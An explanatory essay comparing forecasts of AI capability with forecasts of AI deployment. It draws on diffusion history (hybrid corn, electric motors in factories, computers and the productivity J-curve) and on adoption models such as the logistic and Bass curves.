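# Forecasting how AI is deployed and forecasting what AI can do

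## Capability, adoption and use: what each kind of forecast predicts

People often confuse two kinds of forecasts about artificial intelligence. A capability forecast predicts what an AI system will be able to do under test conditions, usually as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with known answers). A deployment forecast predicts who will use the system, for what, how much and how soon.

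A correct forecast of what a system can do may not predict how many people will use it. In 2024 OpenAI added "thinking" models to its chatbot, ChatGPT. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to that technique. Someone could have forecast those gains without knowing how many people would use the models. Almost a year after the release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used a thinking model on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). Use rose steeply after OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switcher that picked the model automatically. A forecaster in 2024 would have had to foresee that product design decision to predict the rise.

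### The steps between a model and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) splits the process into steps. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. Innovation is building products on those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology, and diffusion is the social process by which adoption spreads through a population.

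In an example from a review in the online law journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms is diffusion. A model's passing the bar exam belongs only to the first step, invention. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan objects that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

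A firm can adopt an AI tool without using it, for example by buying licences that its lawyers ignore. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper on AI in companies, draws on Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, in which an adopter passes through knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. According to the paper, most failures come in the last two stages, after the decision to adopt.

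Use also has a depth, which is the share of an adopter's work or time that involves the technology. Narayanan's slides report that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Either figure could be reported as "AI use", and a forecaster who predicted one well might be badly wrong about the other. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption in American workplaces "widespread but shallow". "Shallow" here means that in most occupations and tasks fewer than half of the workers use generative AI at all, so it describes how many people adopt the technology rather than how many hours they use it.

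"Deployment" has a narrow sense and a wide one. Narayanan and Kapoor use the narrow sense, in which a company deploys a capability by making it available to people in a product. This is why they say that deployment is not diffusion. The wide sense covers everything between a capability and its effects: products, adoption, use and depth of use. Comparing deployment with capability requires the wide sense, because the effects depend on all of these.

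Much of the disagreement over how fast AI is spreading comes from people measuring different steps. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, a figure that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists among the arguments for rapid diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that sign-ups in those two months reflect people's curiosity about a new product, and that the total had apparently only doubled a year later. They're right about what the early figure measures, but Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more by early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent slowdown in growth. Use also varied widely by country, from over half the population in some to probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

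Economists who model AI sometimes use separate equations for capability and adoption. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), capability grows at a constant percentage rate, while the share of automatable tasks that firms actually automate follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. To project capability, a forecaster needs a starting point and a growth rate. Projecting adoption requires the speed of diffusion, the date when adoption rises fastest, and its ceiling.

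### Adding up the uncertainty

Anyone who forecasts an effect of AI is forecasting all of these steps jointly, even if only implicitly. The forecast is a chain of conditional forecasts, each of which assumes that the previous step has happened. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) uses an election to explain how conditional questions differ from ordinary ones. An ordinary question is whether the Democrats will win, and a conditional one is how a win would change the chances of a stock market crash. For a legal research tool, the first question is when a model will be good enough, the second is when someone will sell a usable tool given such a model, and the chain continues in the same way through the later steps.

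Here is an example with invented numbers. The standard deviation is roughly how far the outcome typically lands from the expected value, and the variance is its square.

| Step | Expected delay (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model answers legal research questions reliably | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A company sells a usable tool | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half of law firms adopt it | 6 | 1 | 1 |
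| Lawyers use it for a quarter of their research hours | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Whole chain | 12 | about 3.4 | 11.25 |

When the delays are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is about 3.4 years, not the 5.5 years that comes from adding the standard deviations. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the most uncertain step has a disproportionate effect, and the last step in the chain supplies 80% of the total variance. A perfect capability forecast would remove all uncertainty about the first step but reduce the total standard deviation only to 3.2 years. Halving the standard deviation of the last step would reduce it to 2.1 years.

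The arithmetic doesn't determine which step is most worth forecasting well in practice. If the standard deviations of the first and last steps were swapped, that step would be capability.

The longest step in the table, the six years that law firms take to adopt, adds less than a tenth of the variance, so a slow step does not have to add much uncertainty. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. They may well be right, but that would not mean the pace is hard to forecast, since a delay that reliably takes twenty years is easy to predict.

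The example's weak point is its assumption that the steps are independent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports one argument for rapid diffusion, which is that sufficiently capable systems could adapt to the organisations around them and clear their own deployment bottlenecks. If so, a capability that arrived early would also shorten the later delays, and the errors would add up in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between the first and last steps of the table, the standard deviation of the total rises to about 3.8 years. But if a capability arrives before anyone is ready for it, customers may take longer to adopt it, and the errors would then partly cancel.

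Quantities that multiply behave in a similar way once one takes logarithms, and there is a real case. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that use the same formula. Each multiplies four numbers:

- the share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI, meaning those that AI could do or speed up;
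- the share of those tasks that firms would find profitable to automate;
- the average cost saving;
- labour's share of the value produced.

Acemoglu estimates a productivity gain from AI of 0.66% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel estimate 6.8%, about ten times as much, although none of their inputs differs from his by more than a factor of three.

The widest gap is in exposure, 20% against 60%, which accounts for nearly half of the disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Exposure is mostly a judgement about capability. The profitable share, the input closest to deployment, differs by a factor of 2.2 and accounts for about a third. In a later paper by Anton Korinek and colleagues, which the MIT page lists alongside these two, the diffusion share varies slightly more than the affected tasks. It grows by a factor of 3 between the modest and extreme scenarios, while the affected tasks grow by a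 factor of 2.5. These are disagreements between economists, not measured errors, so they can't settle which input is harder to predict, but they are a reason not to assume that it is always adoption.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is the difference between forecast and outcome. Another is their ratio, and the choice between the two matters more than one might expect.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, included a deployment question about what share of American work hours generative AI would assist. The panel's experts predicted 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page that reproduces the question. The outcome for 2025 was 5.7%, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated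 it*. Benjamin Todd, who was on the panel, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September it had reached 94%.

The work-hours forecast missed by 1.7 percentage points and the mathematics forecast by 62, an error about 36 times as large. The outcomes were 1.4 and 2.9 times the forecasts, respectively, so by ratio the second error looks about twice as large. The mathematics forecast is worse on both measures, but how much worse depends on the measure. Todd argues for ratios because, where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%.

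The ratio of outcome to forecast is a misleading measure of error near a cap. A forecast of 97% on a benchmark can be at most three points too low, however fast AI improves. Revenue has no such cap, so a revenue forecast can be too low by a factor of three from any starting point. Directly comparing errors on a benchmark where scores are near the maximum with errors on a company's sales would therefore make the benchmark forecaster look better for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill.

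Capability and deployment forecasts both use some measures that have an upper limit and some that don't. The share of adults who use AI can't exceed 100%. The evaluation group METR measures capability by the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. Length here means the hours a human expert would need, and it can grow without limit.

One way to compare forecast errors across benchmarks, revenue and users is to forecast dates, because every error is then measured in years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. But the final error is unknown until the event happens, and if a quantity rises by only one point a year, a trivial three-point miss becomes a three-year one.

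Forecasts can also be tested for calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if things to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if their 80% ranges contain the outcome about 80% of the time. This test needs no common unit, so it is useful for comparing forecasts of unlike quantities. But very wide ranges can be calibrated and still useless, and it takes many forecasts to judge whether someone is calibrated. Todd counts three of his LEAP forecasts inside his stated ranges and two outside. The two outside were forecasts of benchmark scores, and both were far too low, while his forecasts of work use and revenue stayed inside. Five forecasts are too few to show much about his calibration, and they show even less about other forecasters'.

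### The claim that deployment is harder to predict

Many people who write about AI believe that its capabilities are easier to forecast than its deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor state in their guide that technical capabilities develop more predictably than AI's social impacts. Nardo (2026) says in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters earned their reputations by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, and that no such line exists for politics, the economy or culture.

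Both rely on the same evidence, *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He foresaw chatbots, models that reason in notes to themselves, and agents. He also expected a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological blocs, which mostly didn't happen. The record is striking, but it is one man's, and his successes and failures don't divide as neatly as the claim requires. Nardo's list of his "mostly technical" successes includes AI revenue high enough by 2023 to pay for training runs of over $100 million, and 2026 as the age of the AI assistant. Those are predictions about products and paying customers. Kokotajlo's mistakes were about politics and culture, where AI's effects come after adoption.

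The claim tested here is that deployment, from the product through to depth of use, is harder to predict than capability, which is narrower than the claim about society at large. A fair test would have the same forecasters predict both over the same time horizon, and score them in a way that does not favour quantities with an upper limit. The answer need not be the same for every kind of deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor say that users' habits tend to change slowly but predictably, and that the uncertain part is the reform of institutions and the problems that many parties have to solve together. If that is right, the claim should fail for measures such as the share of work hours spent using AI next year, and hold where adoption depends on a decision by a regulator or a court.

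The time span should also matter. Current use is a strong guide to use a year ahead, because most people will do next year roughly what they do now. A fifteen-year forecast requires guessing how fast the S-curve climbs and where it levels off, and small errors in the speed compound. Few AI benchmarks last long enough to score a fifteen-year forecast, so the evidence on long spans has to come mostly from older technologies.

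## Hybrid corn and the S-shaped adoption curve

Economists' standard picture of how a technology spreads comes largely from corn. Breeders make hybrid seed by inbreeding separate lines for several years, which weakens them, and then crossing them. The cross restores the plants' vigour and can yield more than ordinary corn. Farmers could save seed from the older open-pollinated corn, which the wind fertilised, but they had to buy hybrid seed again each season. Hybrids nevertheless went from about 0.1% of American corn acreage in 1933 to 96.3% in 1960 (Sutch 2008, *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*).

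At least one person, the corn breeder Henry A. Wallace, forecast this. Griliches (1957) quotes his March 1925 article in *Hybrid Corn*, the dissertation behind the standard picture. Nobody was selling inbred seed at the time, but Wallace was certain that the revolution would come within 10 or 15 years. He was right about Iowa, where the hybrid share of acreage rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. In Alabama, hybrids took about 23 years to get properly started. Wallace also had unusual power over the outcome. He founded a hybrid seed company in 1926 and kept a financial interest in it while he was Secretary of Agriculture, and Sutch credits his department's propaganda with much of the adoption before 1937. His success is therefore weak evidence that an outsider could have made the same forecast.

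### Three numbers for each state

Zvi Griliches had yearly figures for the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed. Almost everywhere they traced an S, and he summarised each one with a logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + (K/P0 − 1)e^(−bt))

- P(t) is the share of acreage under hybrids after t years.
- P0 is the share at the start, when t is zero.
- K is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off.
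- b is the speed.
- e is the constant 2.718.

At any moment, the share P grows at a yearly rate of b × P × (1 − P/K). While P is small, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As P approaches the ceiling K, that factor falls towards zero, and so does growth. The curve is steepest when P is half of K.

Griliches chose the ceilings by eye. He plotted each state's figures on special graph paper, on which a logistic curve becomes a straight line when K is right, and varied K until the points lined up. He then estimated the other two numbers by least squares, using only the years in which adoption was between 5% and 95% of the ceiling. He took the year a state reached 10% of its ceiling as its starting date. The table gives five of his 31 states, with the fourth column calculated from b.

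| State | Starting date | Speed (b) | Years from 12% to 88% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 3.9 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 9.3 | 65% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 8.9 | 94% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 8.9 | 53% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 7.8 | 80% |

The share of acreage planted with hybrid seed depends on both how many farmers use it and how much of their corn they plant with it. Griliches (1960) notes in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. Iowa's steep curve therefore includes both new farmers trying the seed and earlier ones planting more of it.

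### Profit as the explanation

Griliches explained all three numbers by profit. The starting date depended on the seed producers. Hybrid corn was a method of breeding, and breeders had to develop separate varieties for each region's climate, so southern farmers could not have bought good hybrids before the mid-1940s. Companies went first to places where farmers grew a lot of corn close together, because selling there was cheap. In the Corn Belt, salesmen who called on each farmer sold almost 90% of the seed. Those visits would have cost too much in the South, where corn plots were small and scattered, so farmers there had to buy seed at a store.

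He also compared the starting dates with the years in which hybrids first clearly outyielded the old varieties in field trials. Ranking places by each date gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order), and the starting date came about two years after the trial result on average. A yield trial was corn's closest equivalent to a benchmark. Anyone who knew when hybrids would pass it in a given area could have forecast the start of deployment there quite well.

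By Griliches's figures, hybrids yielded roughly 15% to 20% more than the old varieties almost everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre on good land than on poor land. Farmers switched faster where the gain per acre was larger and where they had more acres of corn. Griliches explained the ceilings in the same way. Where the average gain was small, some farmers would have lost money on the seed, so they would never switch. His article cites Edwin Mansfield's study of diesel locomotives, mining machines and other industrial equipment, in which the profit from an innovation and the size of the initial investment accounted for most of the differences in adoption speed.

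Sutch disputes that hybrids were clearly the better buy at the start. Meyers and Rhode (2020), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, quote his arithmetic for Iowa during the Depression. Seed cost about $3 an acre and farmers could expect at most 32 cents a bushel for the crop, so hybrids had to yield about 9 extra bushels an acre to pay for themselves, but field tests had found gains of 4 to 6. Sutch argues that the government's campaign persuaded the first adopters, and that the droughts of 1934 and 1936, which some hybrids survived better, persuaded many of the rest. Meyers and Rhode find that hybrids did tolerate heat better in Iowa but not in the other states they examined. This supports Sutch's account for Iowa, which adopted first, but the later spread elsewhere needs another explanation.

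Both accounts fit the same S-curve, but they would have led to different forecasts in 1935 because nobody could have predicted the 1936 drought from a graph of acreage.

### How the ceilings held up

In 1960 Griliches expected hybrid corn to level off at about 70% to 80% of corn acreage in the South. He thought it had already leveled off in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, at 30% to 60%. He also expected these ceilings to change as hybrids improved.

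Dixon (1980) re-examined Griliches's ceilings with more recent data in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*. Adoption had continued past those ceilings in the late 1950s and the 1960s and reached nearly 100% almost everywhere, according to Meyers and Rhode's summary. For a state that ended near 100%, a ceiling like Louisiana's 53% was too low by almost half.

Lack of data does not explain all of this. Griliches's fitted curve put Alabama at about 70% of acreage in 1956, well past the steep part and close to its supposed limit of 80%. The main reason seems to be that hybrid seed kept getting better and cheaper. Meyers and Rhode estimate that it cost roughly 3.5 times as much as the older kind in the late 1930s and 1.8 times as much by the mid-1950s. Sutch reports a trial in which researchers planted 41 of one company's hybrids, released between 1934 and 1989, in adjacent fields. Yields rose by an average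 of 1.16 bushels an acre for each later year of release. Hybrids could therefore have become profitable by 1965 on land where they lost money in 1950.

Griliches later wrote that he was never entirely happy with a curve driven by time alone (Griliches 1998, *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*). In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a model in which farmers responded to rising relative yields and falling seed prices. This model doesn't need a fixed ceiling, but forecasting with it means forecasting the yields and prices, so it still requires the capability forecast that the S-curve seemed to make unnecessary.

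The shape of the curve was also doubtful. Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki (1982), in *The Diffusion of Innovations*, report that Dixon preferred a different S-curve, the Gompertz, for most states. A Gompertz curve is steepest at about 37% of its ceiling, then approaches it slowly. Someone who fits a symmetrical logistic curve to the same figures may mistake that slow last stretch for the ceiling.

A logistic curve can fit data closely even when the data follow a different curve. Griliches's curves had an r² (the share of variation that a fitted line accounts for) of at least 0.89 in every state, and usually 0.97 or more. But Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki got an r² between 0.95 and 0.99 when they fitted a logistic to artificial data generated from an exponential curve, which has no slow start. In the example they print, the r² was 0.99, but the estimated speed was too low by almost half.

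A forecaster in Alabama in 1948 would have done better to copy Iowa's ceiling, but not its speed. Iowa had reached 100% adoption, which was a better guide to Alabama's long run than the 80% ceiling Griliches fitted to Alabama's own figures. Iowa had gone from 12% to 88% in about four years, however, while on Griliches's curve Alabama needed nearly eight to go from 12% to 88% of its lower ceiling. One crop can't establish a rule, but it makes some sense to take the ceiling from places that are further along and the speed from local data.

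### Estimating a ceiling from early data

Alabama's figures at least continued past the point where growth began to slow. Forecasters of a new technology usually have data for only the first few years, when the ceiling has almost no visible effect. Suppose adoption starts at 1% and b is 0.5 a year. The table compares a technology that will stop at 30% with one that will stop at 90%.

| Year | Ceiling 30% | Ceiling 90% |
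|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 10.8% |
| 7 | 16.0% | 24.4% |
| 10 | 25% | 56% |
| 15 | 30% | 86% |

In year 3 the two curves differ by 0.3 percentage points, but by year 10 the one with the high ceiling is more than twice the other. They start out close because the factor (1 − P/K) is similar for both when adoption is low. At 4% adoption it is 0.87 for the low ceiling and 0.96 for the high one, so growth differs by only about a tenth.

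The table makes the problem look easier than it is because it assumes that the forecaster knows b exactly. If b for the low-ceiling technology is 0.53 instead of 0.50, its adoption also reaches 4.3% in year 3, and the two curves stay within about 0.05 percentage points of each other over those three years. A random survey of 10,000 people that found 3% adoption would have a standard error of about 0.17 points. So even good surveys could not distinguish a technology that will reach under a third of the population from one that will reach nearly all of it.

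### The Bass model

The logistic curve describes how a technology spreads but doesn't explain why people adopt it. Mansfield proposed, by analogy with epidemics, that a non-user becomes more likely to switch as the number of users nearby grows. According to Meyers and Rhode, Everett Rogers criticised Griliches for leaving out this kind of learning from others.

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, put the idea into the form that most sales forecasters now use. In his 1969 model, the chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so at time t, per unit of time, is

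p + qF(t)

where F(t) is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The coefficient p, for innovation, covers influences from outside the group, such as advertising, and works even when nobody has adopted yet. The coefficient q, for imitation, covers the influence of existing adopters. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.4, a non-adopter's chance is 1% a year at launch and 21% a year once half of the eventual adopters have joined. New adoptions peak about nine years after launch. If p is zero, the model reduces to the logistic curve, with q in the place of b.

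The phrase "eventual adopters" hides the ceiling. Call it m, and let N be the number of adopters so far, so that F is N/m. Multiplying the chance of adoption by the number of people left gives the rate of new adoptions:

pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

Early on, N is small and the last term has little effect. The data then determine pm and q − p, but many ceilings are compatible with those two values. For example, a ceiling of 30% of the population with p at 0.01 and q at 0.40 gives nearly the same two values as a ceiling of 90% with p at 0.0033 and q at 0.393. When 3% of the population have adopted, the model gives new adoptions of 1.35 percentage points a year with the lower ceiling and 1.43 with the higher one. At 15%, it gives 3.2 and 5.2.

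Estimates from real data go wrong in the way one would expect from this. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) observe that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have adopted by the last period in the data. A forecaster who believed such an estimate at 10% adoption would conclude that growth was nearly over. The paper also notes that the estimated imitation coefficient tends to fall as later observations are added and the estimated ceiling rises.

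*The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* reports that the drift can also go the opposite way, depending on how lopsided the true curve is. Nobody knows how lopsided it is before the bend, so forecasters can't correct the error simply by raising their ceiling estimates.

### The same curve applied to AI

Early data can't show where an S-curve will level off, so people who draw S-curves for AI have to get the ceiling from somewhere else. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (March 2026), the economic model of AI adoption mentioned earlier, Xupeng Chen assumes that AI will be able to do 60% of all tasks and that firms will eventually automate 80% of those, which gives a ceiling of 48% of all tasks. The 60% is the midpoint of a range from 40% to 80% that he bases on studies of the tasks in each job.

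Chen does not estimate either input from AI adoption so far. He does use American data on occupations to estimate whether pay has lagged in the jobs most exposed to AI. He treats the speed of diffusion as critical and simulates several adoption scenarios. He calls the exercise a stress test and not a forecast, and an assumed ceiling is reasonable for a stress test.

It would be fragile as a forecast. Varying only the share of automatable tasks across Chen's own range moves the ceiling from 32% to 64%. Two logistic curves with those ceilings, both starting at 1% with a speed of 0.5, are only about 0.2 percentage points apart in year 3. The 60% is a judgement about capability, so an error in it would show up years later as a failed forecast of deployment.

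## Electric motors, computers and the delay before large effects

Factory owners who bought electric motors waited much longer for the main benefit than farmers who planted hybrid corn, who got the extra yield at the next harvest. By 1919 motors made up more than half of the power capacity that drove machinery in American factories, but manufacturing productivity didn't start growing rapidly until the 1920s. Someone who had forecast the spread of motors perfectly could still have misjudged the timing of their large effects by a decade or more.

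The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990 by comparing the dynamo, or electric generator, with the computer. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) defended the comparison and explained its limits. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used the engineering journals of the time to describe in detail what happened inside the factories.

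### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and turning the shafts alone could take a third to three quarters of the engine's power. If a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

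American factories probably began using electric motors in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill gained cheap water power from a dam upriver, but work inside the building went on as before.

During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off a department that had no work, and they typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel for generating electricity was usually only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so the savings reduced that cost by less than 1%.

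The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so separate motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. But manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and overhead cranes could reach every part of the floor. Machines ran at steadier speeds in brighter, cleaner rooms, and a growing firm could add a building without rehanging its shafts. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Their output had often risen by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers.

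The companies that sold electric motors hadn't predicted all of their benefits. An engineer at one of them recalled promising customers savings of 20% to 60% on coal, and the customers then found other savings as well. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power of shafts and belts. An estimate of electricity's value based on its first use, as a cheaper way to turn a shaft, would have been far too low.

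### Why the gains came after 1919

The table uses horsepower and productivity figures from a 1982 memorandum by Devine, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The shares are the horsepower of electric motors divided by the horsepower of everything that drove machinery.

| Year | Electric share of drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
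|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 4.8% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 24.7% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53.1% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

The electric share more than doubled between 1909 and 1919, but output per hour rose by only 12%, the smallest gain of the four decades. Over the next ten years it rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, went up by half.

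A motor that turns an old line shaft and a motor on a lathe count the same toward the electric share, so the share measures adoption but not how factories used the motors. Nobody collected full figures on the three arrangements, but Devine concludes from the engineering debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive became the usual form only after World War I. David found that the switch to unit drive was strongly associated with the productivity surge of 1919 to 1929.

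Two decades passed between Crocker's summary and that surge. Toolmakers built their machines for belts and pulleys, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend. Cheap power from utilities also came late. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919. Few owners would scrap equipment that still worked, so utilities had more success selling unit drive to firms that were building new plants. Some older factories kept their line shafts until the 1960s.

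In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was perfectly confident that individual motors would soon drive even very small machines. He was right about where factories would end up, and Crocker's reports from the first adopters showed the size of the gain early. But people misjudged the timing. The change took about twenty years, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many purposes.

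Motors can't be credited with the whole surge. Devine's memorandum cites the historian Alfred Chandler, who dates the maturing of large firms run by salaried managers to the same years. Economists have also looked for the link between electrification and productivity in other industrial countries, and in some of them they haven't found it.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. Economists often measure productivity as total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In the United States it grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

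David replied that people were looking too early. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. By that measure, the economy of the late 1980s had got about as far with computers as factories had got with electricity around 1900. He also showed that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after its adoption has passed the halfway mark.

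Many offices adopted personal computers in a way that resembled group drive. They added the computers to an existing mainframe and used them as terminals for it, which increased the amount of equipment without changing how anyone worked. Owning a personal computer could cost an organisation ten times the purchase price, mostly for support and training, and faster chips did little to reduce those costs.

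American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, although part of the improvement came from companies that made computers rather than those that used them. Growth slowed again after the mid-2000s. David had found that computers' share of equipment services grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997, almost exactly as fast as factory-floor motors had spread between 1899 and 1914, but he warned that such matches are probably coincidences. He wrote that the future path depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make.

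*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure productivity. A general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy can use and that prompts further inventions, requires a lot of spending on assets such as new procedures and training. National accounts mostly leave these assets out.

In an invented example, a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For five years, ten of them stop producing to design new procedures and train their colleagues. Statisticians count all 100 workers as an input but don't count the procedures as an output, so measured productivity falls by 10%. In the sixth year everyone returns to production and the procedures add five units a year, so measured output rises from 90 to 105 units and measured productivity rises by 17%. A fuller accounting would treat the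 procedures as an asset that took 50 units of forgone output to make and returns 10% a year. By that accounting, output never fell, and the firm then earned an ordinary return on an investment. The official figures first understated output and then overstated its growth, and on a graph the dip and recovery look like a J.

In a 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues re-estimated American total factor productivity after adding back the missing assets for computer hardware and software. Their estimate was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3% a year, so official growth was still too low decades after firms had started to buy computers. They found the strongest effects for software, and small but growing effects from AI.

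This makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret before the outcome is known. They could mean that firms are investing heavily in a technology that will pay off, or that the technology is a disappointment. David concedes that some of the spending goes to approaches that fail. Looking for the investment itself helps. He cites studies in which firms that used computers heavily also spent more on training and reorganisation, and in which investors valued such firms well above the worth of their physical assets. A forecaster who found neither sign would have less reason to expect a J-curve.

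### Average delays across countries

Electricity and computers are only two cases, so forecasters would like a base rate from a larger sample. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries, from steamships to the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. In their 2008 draft, the average was 47 years, the median was 35 and the standard deviation was 39.

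Comin and Hobijn inferred these dates from statistics such as shipping tonnage or the number of telephones, rather than looking them up in historical records. In their model, use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and then slows, so a country where use is still growing quickly must have adopted the technology recently. They estimate that steam and motor ships, which date from a 1788 patent, were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They discarded about a third of the draft's 1,278 estimates, most of them because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented.

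The delays have become much shorter. The average lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, a trend that began long before the digital era. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

The draft's average would have given a forecaster little precision, since one standard deviation either side of it runs from 8 to 86 years. Knowing the country helps a little, because country differences account for about 30% of the variance, and removing them would reduce the standard deviation from 39 years to about 33. Differences between technologies account for 66%, but the typical lag of a technology that has just appeared isn't yet known. The trend toward shorter lags is a better guide, but it fails when extended to AI. At 4.3 years per decade, a 15-year lag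 shrinks to zero in 35 years. Personal computers date from the 1970s, so the trend would give a technology from the late 2010s, such as today's language models, a lag of less than zero.

The 45-year average is also easy to misuse. Most of the 166 countries were far from where the technologies were invented, so the average doesn't estimate how long American firms will take to adopt AI. And the lag covers only the time before a country starts to use a technology, whereas in American factories the slow part began after that.

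Comin and Hobijn also chose major technologies, but a forecaster doesn't know whether a new technology will become major. Machines that did only word processing were one of the largest markets for task-specific computers in the 1970s, but by the mid-1980s personal computers were rapidly displacing them. A sample of major technologies leaves out cases like this, so its average measures only how long adoption takes when a technology succeeds. This may be a minor worry for AI as a whole, since hundreds of millions of people already use it. For a particular application, such as an AI tutor or a legal research tool, the chance of failure could matter more than the average delay.

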